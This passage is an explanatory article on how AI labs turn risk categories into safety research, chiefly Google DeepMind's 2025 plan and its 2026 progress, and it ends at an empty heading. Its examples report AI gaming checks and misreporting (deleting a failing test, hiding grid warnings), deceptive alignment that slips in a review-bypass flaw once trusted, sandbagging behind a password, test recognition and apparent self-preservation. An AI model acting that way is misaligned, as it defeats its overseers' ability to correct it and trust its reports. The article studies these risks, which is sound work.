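# How frontier AI labs derive safety research plans from categories of risk

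## From a list of risks to a research plan

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at the edge of what the technology can do. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are three of them. All three publish plans that name the kinds of harm their models could cause and the research that should prevent it. Such a plan is a research roadmap: a published statement of the safety research or safety goals a lab intends to pursue. The work on it may fail. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who wrote Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present it as a roadmap and not a solution, because many of its research problems are still open. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they illustrate with a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

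A lab cannot study every conceivable harm separately, and mostly doesn't need to, because many harms have the same remedy. For example, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests helps prevent both fraud and poisoning, but it does little about a model that causes harm nobody requested. Labs therefore sort risks into categories before choosing research, and this sorting largely determines what they study.

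Developers, experts and lawmakers sort AI risks in different ways. Google DeepMind groups them by the kind of remedy they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with malfunctions ranging from fabricated facts to AI systems that escape everyone's control. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, classifies risks by outcome. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Because the definition requires a single incident, it would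 rarely cover harm that builds up slowly across many companies, however large that harm grew.

### Four kinds of harm

Four terms recur in the labs' plans and in the arguments about them.

Misuse is harm that an AI system causes because a user deliberately directs it to, against the developer's intent. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write a message that appears to come from the victim's bank.

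Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's intent. For example, a coding assistant told to fix a program might delete the test that the program fails and report that everything works. Google DeepMind uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the system knows that the developer did not intend the result.

A mistake occurs when an AI system causes harm without knowing that its output would be harmful. For example, a recipe assistant might recommend a sauce containing nuts to someone with a nut allergy because it has an outdated list of the sauce's ingredients.

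Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Suppose every petrol station in a town lets software set its prices, the programs learn to match one another's increases, and drivers pay more. No owner set out to fix prices, and it would barely help if one owner switched the software off.

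These are categories of causes, and one event can have several. If the coding assistant deleted the test because it misidentified the test as obsolete, that is a mistake. If a contractor told it to fake the result, that is misuse. If its developer released it half-tested because a rival was about to launch, there is a structural cause as well.

### Where the division came from

The early technical work dealt with accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and sorted them by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may have given the robot the wrong goal, so that it knocks over a vase to clean faster (a side effect) or covers a mess with something it cannot see through (reward hacking, or gaming the measure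 of success). The goal may be right but impractical to check often, as when the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones but cannot ask about every object. Or the robot may go wrong while learning, by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket or by carrying office habits onto a factory floor. In the newer vocabulary, some of these accidents are misalignment and some are mistakes. The paper mentioned misuse in one line, as "abuse", in a list of related problems.

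Two of the same researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then co-wrote a report on that omission, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered only cases in which someone uses or compromises an AI system to undermine another's security. They distinguished this subject from AI safety, which they took to be about unintended harm. They also left out threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competing groups cut corners on safety, though they called those threats "real, important, and urgent".

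Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, address risks that fit neither category. They treat the split between accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach and add structure as a "perspective" that should complement both, although they are often credited with a three-way division. They argue that the existing split draws attention only to the last step before the harm, to the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one much-debated reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped bring on a war, although the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

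A perspective is hard to assign to a research team, and later writers turned the structural perspective into a category of risk, which they often set aside. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper on which alignment research governments and charities should fund, recommends that funders favour work that reduces accident or misuse risks, and it puts structural risk out of scope. Allan Dafoe himself co-wrote the Google DeepMind plan, which names structural risks as one of its four areas but leaves them to others.

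### From harm to evidence

Getting from a category of risk to a piece of research requires five steps, whatever they are called. One of Google DeepMind's examples of misuse, a hacker using an AI model to help attack critical infrastructure, can illustrate all five.

1. The harm: a successful attack on, say, a power grid.
2. The threat model, a concrete account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. It has to settle what sort of hacker this is, what that person could do unaided, and which part of the attack the model would supply.
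3. The point where someone could stop it. The model could refuse, a monitor could notice the attempt, the lab could limit access to vetted users, or good security could keep thieves from copying the model. These are safeguards, measures that stop people from turning a model's abilities to harm. The grid operator could also repair its weak points first.
4. The research question, for instance how to train refusals that hold up when a determined user keeps rephrasing the request.
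5. Evidence that the answer works. A team of testers tries to defeat the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can.

The evidence then goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the lab argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once a model has that ability, the lab has to argue instead that its safeguards have withstood attack.

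Labs switch from one argument to the other at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection is required. They write their thresholds into a safety framework, a policy linking what their models can do to the protections they will apply. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. California now requires a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish it, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

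A framework can leave out plans for research, though. In AGORA's copy of the law, the ten subjects that a Californian framework must cover include thresholds, protections, outside assessment and cybersecurity, but not research. A lab may promise strong protection at a threshold without saying how it will learn to build that protection.

### Where the chain breaks

Deriving a research plan from a list of risks can fail before any research starts if a harm is left off the list. Brundage's group, Guest's group and Google DeepMind's group each gave a sensible reason for narrowing their scope, but all three left out the harms that come from competition and incentives.

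A threat model can fail by naming the wrong cause. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, early commentary blamed the car's vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. A research plan based on the early commentary would have funded work on better vision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which tests the 2016 list of problems against real failures, draws on the official investigation to add that Uber's managers could check recordings of their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. The investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The paper also examines a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which the driver could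 have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too heavily to react.

A lab tends to look for ways to prevent harm within its own operations, but the harm may happen through systems it doesn't control. If one developer protects its model and another does not, an attacker will use the unprotected one, as Shah and colleagues concede. Their approach to misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will arise in models that a few large developers control. If those abilities come instead from combining several parts that anyone can rebuild, guarding one part would not prevent misuse. Models with published weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, already pose a similar problem because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

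Research questions drift towards what researchers are able to study. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an oncology adviser built on IBM's Watson. Raji and Dobbe write that privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead, and the programme closed before any doctor used it with a real patient. Progress on one category of risk can also make another worse. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. One tester said it did its best to satisfy any request, however vile. The training made the model more obedient to users, which also made it easier to misuse.

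The weakest part of this process at present is probably the evidence. Test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is little evidence that it will behave well in real use. Guest and colleagues add that reassurance may itself do harm by leading others to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. They also warn of a "dangerous valley", in which safety work makes a system good enough for its developer to release but not good enough for the release to benefit society.

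### Working backward and working forward

Researchers can choose projects by working backward from a future harm or forward from problems they can study now. To work backward, they ask what the harm would require, and so what would prevent it.

The main argument for working forward is that it produces results others can check. Amodei and colleagues argued that extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines invite imprecise speculation. They preferred problems "ready for experimentation today", such as building a speech recogniser that detects when it is unsure of an unfamiliar accent. They did not think this meant neglecting the future, since they expected the same basic problems to matter more as systems grew more capable. Raji and Dobbe would go further and draw safety problems from failures that have happened, then check them against such failures. They have a point, because the 2016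 list was practical but its main example was an imaginary robot.

The case for working backward is that some harms allow no second attempt. Shah and colleagues give the example of Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. They confine the argument to severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. For most other risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. A fatal self-driving car crash does not meet their threshold for severe harm, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The Uber crash is therefore limited evidence against their argument. Investigators could find its true cause afterwards, but working backward is meant for harms that may leave nobody able to investigate.

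Both sides accept some version of what the literature calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early on thin evidence may produce the wrong protection, but waiting for proof may mean waiting until the harm has happened. Google DeepMind's compromise is to work now on risks whose necessary capabilities it can already foresee and to defer the rest until there is more evidence. This assumes that AI abilities will not jump ahead without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. If they do, the deferred risks will arrive before the research on them is done.

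The approach that suits a risk can also change over time. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead and included automated hacking among the new attacks they expected. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 study of how California is carrying out its law, lists models finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws among documented events. Researchers preparing for AI hackers once had to work backward from a forecast, but they can now start from incident reports.

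## Google DeepMind's 2025 plan and its four risk areas

Google DeepMind published the plan by Shah and colleagues on 2 April 2025. The 145-page document has thirty authors, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The authors state their assumptions and the choices that follow from each, so a reader who rejects an assumption can see which research depends on it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the plan, but in *On Google's Safety Plan* he praised the company for sharing it, because he considers a published plan much better than a private one, and a private one much better than none.

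### Sorting risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy. Defences against a malicious person differ greatly from defences against a malicious AI, so a risk's area depends mostly on who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the real world is complicated. Structural risks come from incentives and culture.

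This rule divides some familiar risks among several areas. The first International AI Safety Report treated loss of control as a single subject, but Shah and colleagues split it across three areas. They classify it as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI loose, because the defences would resemble those against terrorists seeking weapons. It is misalignment if the AI escapes against everyone's wishes, and a structural risk if people hand over one decision after another until they no longer run anything.

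Google DeepMind says that its four risk areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Google DeepMind would apply the measures for both areas in such a case, and it leaves to later work whether combined risks need measures of their own.

Zvi calls the four areas "kind of a taxonomy of fault" and doubts that fault is a good guide to prevention. One of his examples is a user who asks in good faith for the wrong thing and gets it. He suggests widening the category of mistakes to include human ones. Sorting risks by fault is useful only if risks with the same culprit need the same remedy. That isn't true of structural risks, which Google DeepMind says often need a separate approach each, so that area is closer to a list of leftovers.

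### One power cut, four causes

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a regional power grid and overloads a transmission line, which burns out and leaves thousands of homes without power. They class this as a mistake because the agent did not know that the line needed maintenance. Engineers could give the agent better records or test it on a small part of the network first. They could also install a shield, a separate check that blocks any action outside safe limits, as engineers did for an AI system that cooled data centres.

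Now suppose an outsider caused the same damage by using an AI model to break into the grid's control system. Better maintenance records would not have helped. The remedies are those already described for such an attack, including refusals, vetted access and repairs to the grid's weak points.

In a third version, which illustrates misalignment, the agent had the maintenance records all along. During training it earned a reward for every day without a planned shutdown, so it learned to hide warnings that would lead to one. Its overseers need a way to find out what it knows, and its developers need to stop rewarding concealment. Giving the agent more information wouldn't help because it already had the records, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help because it didn't receive any.

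Structural risks, the last area, can cause harm even when every agent does what its owner wants. Suppose five power companies let their agents run lines closer to the limit because their competitors do and it makes electricity cheaper. One hot evening a line fails, and no neighbouring network has the spare capacity to take up the load. A regulator could require spare capacity, but retraining any one agent would change little. The plan leaves out both structural risks and mistakes, which Google DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to handle.

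Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knew, and it uses "know" very broadly. A harm counts as misalignment if it has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a simple detector to read it from the model's internal activity. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning it lies in the system's surroundings, the harm is a mistake. For example, an AI makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. By this test, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority is misaligned, even though it isn't scheming.

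Misalignment arises from the model or its training, so researchers can look for it by examining the model. For the other three risk areas, they also have to study the setting in which people use the model. Misalignment is therefore a convenient subject for an AI lab, which has the model but often knows little about the setting.

### Five assumptions and what each selects

The authors first assume that frontier AI will keep coming from the current paradigm, which combines large amounts of computation and data, systems that learn and search, and steadily better algorithms. They cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. Systems that learn need a signal showing which actions were good, so supplying a correct signal becomes the central research problem. If progress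 within the paradigm stalled, much of the plan would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. If another paradigm replaced it, the authors would have to rethink the plan.

Google DeepMind also assumes that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level, as chess programs did. The best program was rated 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating a human has reached is 2882. People cannot reliably judge work far beyond their own abilities, so this assumption leads Google DeepMind to research ways of using AI to help supervise AI.

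Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Nolan (2025) reported this as a prediction in the headline *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, but their argument does not require the date to be likely. Even if it is only possible, a lab needs protections that it could put in place at short notice. They call this an "anytime" approach. It favours methods that fit into today's training and leaves out slower research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and the science of why deep learning works. They still think such research deserves investment. Zvi doubts that anyone else will do enough of it, since he considers universities too slow and too short of resources.

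The fourth assumption is that AI might speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research again. To ask whether such a loop could sustain itself, Shah and colleagues borrow a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into it. Then

(dA/dt) / A = θ × I^λ / A^β

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, effort rises in step with efficiency, so I = cA. Substituting this gives

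dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the final exponent is above 1 and growth in the model accelerates until it becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas the growth rate falls if λ is smaller. The best data come from computer chess, where economists estimate the ratio λ/β at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only a little more than one standard error below 1. In other fields, such as computer vision, the median estimates are above 1 but not significantly so.

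The model leaves out the time and computing power that experiments take, which biases its growth estimate upward. It also leaves out new computers, and this biases the estimate downward. The authors claim only that a runaway loop is possible, and the model doesn't prove that one will happen. That possibility is enough to affect planning, because if AI research might accelerate sharply, safety research has to accelerate with it, so AI will have to do more of the safety research.

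The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general ability will not make large jumps without matching jumps in inputs. This lets researchers test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan therefore defers work on superintelligence, AI systems that edit their own weights, and goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns after training. DeepMind thought goal drift was distant partly because AI was poor at learning new skills on the spot, the ability that the ARC-AGI puzzles test. That judgement needs rechecking whenever ARC-AGI scores rise, and Zvi suspected that it was already wrong.

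### How models become misaligned

In this account, misalignment has two sources. One is specification gaming, which includes the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the plan, gives the example of an AI that has to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that others have already booked. The other source is goal misgeneralisation, in which the rewards are consistent with more than one goal and the AI learns one that leads it astray in new situations.

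Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They imagine a coding AI whose reward depends on how many of its changes go live, and which comes to want its changes to go live. While reviewers watch closely, it behaves much as it would if it wanted to write good code. Once the developers trust it and supervise it less, it slips in a flaw that lets it publish code without review.

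Such an AI would need a faulty reward, a misgeneralised long-term goal and the ability to plan. The authors think planning ability is very likely to emerge and faulty rewards are hard to avoid. They are least sure about the long-term goal because nobody had yet seen misgeneralisation produce one, and they rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) commended Google DeepMind, a competitor, for being honest about the problem and wondered why more people weren't alarmed. He imagined a carmaker announcing that its new trucks sometimes break the speed limit when they think nobody is watching, and that no one is exactly sure why.

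### Amplified oversight and debate

The misalignment agenda starts from the principle that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and if they always judged correctly whether to endorse them. Nobody can do this for everything a model produces, so the plan begins with one output at a time. Amplified oversight aims to make a person's verdict on that output as good as if the person understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Dragan and colleagues illustrate the need with Move 37, a move by the company's Go program AlphaGo that even experts did not at first recognise as good. An overseer who rated it poorly would have trained the program to play worse.

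Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of an AI try to expose flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. They give the example of an AI that drafts a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, and training requires many such checks, so a second AI looks for flaws. Suppose it points to a clause on page 2,100 that lets the supplier end the contract without notice. The first AI replies that a clause on page 40 overrides this, and the second answers that the clause on page 40 applies only in the first year. The judge now needs to read only those two clauses to decide which AI is right. If the second AI wins, training penalises the first, which learns not to leave flaws that a rival could expose.

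This approach has a basis in complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. A judge who listens to two perfect debaters could in principle decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP and is thought to be much larger. The judge follows only one line of argument, but the debaters choose each move by taking all the possible arguments into account.

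The theory helps only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater might say that page 40 applies when discussing one clause and deny it when discussing another. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this by letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask a direct question and hold the opponent to the answer. Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. These are long arguments with one false step that neither debater can identify. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge why. This was still an open problem in April 2025.

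The experiments that Shah and colleagues review are less encouraging than the theory. Most used a reading test in which the debaters could see a whole text and the judge could see only short quotations. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies with human debaters and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Zachary Kenton, who co-wrote the plan, led a study that included tasks where the debaters had no extra information. On those tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly. Training models to debate has worked somewhat better, and Arnesen and colleagues used it to improve judges' accuracy by about 4 per cent.

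Zvi Mowshowitz thought amplified oversight was close to hopeless. He suggested testing it by having people who cannot code judge AI-written code with AI help, as a stand-in for ordinary people judging superhuman AI. David Rein had already tried something similar in 2024, with models debating about code before judges who had no coding experience, and DeepMind's plan describes his findings as mostly negative. As of 2025, debate was promising in theory but not yet a working method. DeepMind chose it anyway because researchers can study its theory before superhuman AI exists. The main alternative is to train a model on weak human feedback and hope it generalises well, and DeepMind was less hopeful of understanding and controlling that.

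### From a good signal to a well-behaved model

If debate or a similar method works, the lab can tell good answers from bad ones. It still has to train a model on those verdicts, and each verdict is expensive to produce. In the step Shah and colleagues call guiding model behaviour, researchers try to make each verdict more useful for training. A rater who picks the better of two answers conveys at most one bit of information, however long the choice took. A written critique or a mark for each step of a long task conveys more. Developers can also train a cheaper model to predict the verdicts and let it do most of the rating.

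A model may do well on every training example and still fail on something new. Robust training widens the range of examples and concentrates on those most likely to cause failures. Researchers can have AI systems search for inputs that make the model behave badly, or pick cases where the model's uncertainty is high. For the agent running the power grid, they might simulate storms, false sensor readings and an inattentive supervisor.

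A deceptive model could still wait to misbehave until it sees a cue that its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to recognise. One response is to alter the model's internal activity directly so that it behaves as though it had seen the cue, then train away any bad behaviour that appears. If training fails altogether, a second line of defence is meant to limit the harm a misaligned model can do.

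Zvi objects that these steps are a plan for detecting misalignment. A lab that trains away the misbehaviour it can see may be teaching the model to look aligned. Shah and colleagues share this worry, so they advise labs not to use the same technique both to train a model and to check the result. For example, a lab that inspects a model's internal activity for signs of deception should be wary of also training the model against those signs, because the model may learn to hide them.

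Three other lines of research, which the authors call enablers, support this work. One aims to build models that can detect their own uncertainty, so that developers can use expensive human judgments where they matter most. Another, interpretability, might reveal whether a model that passes every test is only pretending to be safe, but the authors wrote that it could not yet be used this way.

The third enabler is safer design patterns, which may give up some performance for safety. One of them is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). For example, a coding AI might first write tests and then write code to pass them. If developers reward only the final success, the AI can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests separately for how useful they look and doesn't have to spot the trick. A crude version of MONA might leave the AI unable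 to plan far ahead.

### Evidence that training worked

In a stress test, a team picks an assumption behind the argument for a safety method and tries to show that the assumption is false. Shah and colleagues cite a case from 2018, when researchers at a leading conference presented several defences against images designed to fool image-recognition software. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the other. A more reassuring result came from Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained a capable model to act like a weaker one unless given a password, then found that further training on expert examples could often restore the hidden ability. Researchers learn more from an attack that succeeds than from one that fails, since a different team might have succeeded.

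The results go into a safety case, of which the authors describe four kinds for misalignment.

- Inability: the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. This suited the models of early 2025, but the authors expected that it might soon stop applying.
- Supervision: if the model produced harmful outputs, the developer would notice and prevent the harm.
- Incentives: training rewarded the intended goal, so the model should have learned it. It is hard to show that training covered enough of the situations that the model will meet.
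- Understanding: researchers know the model's workings well enough to certify it without trying every input. The authors considered this far off.

Only inability and supervision were reasonably concrete in 2025, and neither requires the model to be aligned. The plan's first line of defence is training an aligned model, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there was no reliable method for assessing how misaligned a model is, so a lab that succeeded would have had no good way to prove it. MONA is most useful when overseers would have missed the problem, and in those cases it is similarly hard to collect evidence that it helped.

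### Differences from Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind considers its plan most similar to one that Anthropic published in 2023, but with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. It considers its plan less similar to OpenAI's 2022 plan, which focused on automating alignment research. Google DeepMind would use automation to speed up that research, but automating it is not the plan's main aim.

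The difference may be smaller than it sounds. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will ultimately have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, and that each generation of aligned AI will help align the next, a process they call bootstrapping. Zvi thinks this is the core of the plan. He recalls that aligning AI was once the task his community least wanted to give to AI, because an AI would have to be extremely well aligned to do it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. Bootstrapping needs an AI that tries its best, and a misaligned AI that a lab has only kept from causing severe harm might do poor research or sabotage it, which people could find hard to detect.

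### The dispute over continuity

Approximate continuity still allows for some surprises, and DeepMind's plan can tolerate them if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly improves at one narrow task will probably still lack other skills that a complex and harmful plan would require.

Their evidence comes partly from the history of technology. Katja Grace and colleagues looked for sudden leaps and found several worth more than a century of earlier progress, but these were rare. Broad measures of AI ability have also been fairly predictable. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation used to train the model. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent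 correct in one step. The two they describe came with roughly ten times as much computation or more. They acknowledge that a technique discovered outside the lab could suddenly improve a model already in public use.

Zvi called the plan's continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He cited GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as relatively discontinuous jumps, at least as outsiders saw them. A release can look sudden to users even though its developers saw gradual progress. A member of the plan's team replied under the review that these jumps fell well within the team's definition of continuity and that the team intended to handle larger ones. The team member also conceded that the team could be wrong about discontinuous jumps.

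That answers the examples, but two of Zvi's other points still hold. First, abilities can grow steadily while behaviour changes abruptly, because a strategy such as deceiving an overseer may not be worth trying until the model is good enough to succeed. Second, a lab that plans mainly for gradual progress still needs to decide in advance who can stop the work after a sudden leap, and what happens next. One reader of the review thought that some form of the assumption was reasonably likely to hold, but not likely enough to use in a safety case. This seems right, because a safety case, unlike a research plan, has to hold even if the most likely future doesn't happen.

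The definition also offers less protection than it seems to, because it relates ability to inputs rather than to time. If AI systems start to do most AI research, the research effort could multiply within months, and abilities could leap in the same months without violating the assumption. People would be safe only if safety research sped up as much as the rest of AI research. Shah and colleagues expect the two to accelerate at roughly similar rates at first, since both involve tasks such as running experiments. They find the longer term hard to predict and leave it to future work.

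Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, still held this view at the end of the year. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025, reports that Shah expects to see problems coming. Shah, who stressed at the start of the interview that he was giving his own opinions, accepted that there is some risk when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, because methods that worked until then might fail. He thought researchers could already make progress on the underlying problems, including how to oversee superhuman systems. In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the project. The team therefore relies on continuity to be able to see later problems coming.

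## What Google DeepMind worked on after publishing its plan

In July 2026, fifteen months after the plan came out, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team published *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. They write that planning documents, including the 2025 plan, have been very useful for organising the team's work and keeping it focused on the right goals.

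That claim is hard to check from outside. The account goes back to August 2024, eight months before the plan, so parts of the plan may only describe work the team was already doing. The plan is also broad enough to cover most safety research. Work that departed from the plan is therefore more informative than work that matched it.

| Area of work in July 2026 | Place in the 2025 plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
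| Amplified oversight | First step in training an aligned model, with debate as the main method | Planned |
| Frontier safety (risk assessment and protections) | Main way of dealing with misuse | Planned, and now spread across many Google teams |
| Alignment evaluations | Evidence that training worked | Planned, with limited success |
| Monitoring | Second line of defence | Planned, with a higher priority |
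| Interpretability | Support for other methods | Changed |
| Deep Alignment | No area of its own | New |
| Causal alignment (theory of agency) | Close to the slow theoretical work that the plan left out | New to the plan |

Keeping models' reasoning readable and monitoring the AI agents that Google uses internally both became priorities.

The plan left out agent foundations, but the team kept some theorists, whose work appears in the last row. They proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can identify the agent's beliefs from its behaviour without assuming it is highly rational. Shah and Farquhar list no separate area for uncertainty estimation or robust training, although the plan had a place for each. Some of that work may be unpublished or happening elsewhere, since the team also advised more than 70 outside projects in two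 years.

### The move away from sparse autoencoders

While a language model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, because the model uses the same numbers for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that researchers train to describe this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. One feature might be active when the text is legal language, and another when it contains faulty code.

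Let x be the original list of numbers, f the strengths of the features, and x̂ the copy of x that the autoencoder rebuilds from those features. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features that people can understand or use. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the features meaningful, but they have to test this separately.

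In August 2024, the team's interpretability research focused on sparse autoencoders. The researchers then tried them on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort to other topics. Shah and Farquhar give no date for this shift, so it may have come before the plan, which already treated interpretability as too immature to certify a model as safe.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team now starts from a problem, looks for any method that helps, and measures progress on smaller tasks that stand in for the real one. One such method is a probe, a simple detector that researchers train to recognise one thing in a model's internal activity. The team helped build probes into Gemini's protections against misuse. A probe can find only what its makers already know to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might in principle reveal a concept that nobody had thought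 to list. The team's work is now more useful but less focused on discovering such concepts.

Google DeepMind also investigates why models do alarming things. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. A developer who mistook this for self-preservation might have trained the model against it and left the instructions unchanged. That developer would have misidentified the cause, like someone who blamed the Uber car's vision for the crash in Tempe.

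The team has not dropped sparse autoencoders entirely. It included them in Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that lets outside researchers study Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Deep Alignment

For years the team avoided safety problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It preferred more conceptual approaches that might still work on superintelligent systems. Researchers in Deep Alignment, a relatively new area, now take on these current problems. They look for projects whose results are likely to carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production.

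Shah and Farquhar's main argument for the change is that current models are probably similar to the first AI systems that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of transferring directly to those systems. Choices made now may also persist in later models. And if automated AI research arrives soon, near-future versions of Gemini will be doing it, so those are the models the team needs to align.

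The published studies concern post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a huge body of text. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. One study found that supervised fine-tuning drives Gemini's safety properties. A second examined why simple filters for removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data fail. A third explored training on artificial documents written to instil good principles.

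Shah said in his 80,000 Hours interview that debate, another part of the plan, would look pretty pointless without reinforcement learning, because debate is meant to supply better scores for that training. If Gemini's safety depends mostly on the examples it imitates, debate may have little to improve in today's models, even if later models need it badly.

The main uncertainty is whether the work will transfer. In the same interview, Shah said that the success of alignment methods on current systems was not much evidence about the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose arguments people struggle to follow. Current models do not yet pose those problems. This is compatible with the case for Deep Alignment, which concerns only the first systems able to speed up research substantially. But Deep Alignment covers only one stage of the plan, because bootstrapping requires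 those systems to then help align their more capable successors.

Shah saw little need to prepare for that handover. In line with the plan, he expected AI to speed up safety research along with other AI research, as long as the company is willing to spend computing power on safety research. He also guessed that AI might take about a decade to match human AI researchers. Deep Alignment is partly a precaution in case he is wrong about that.

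### Debate with probabilities

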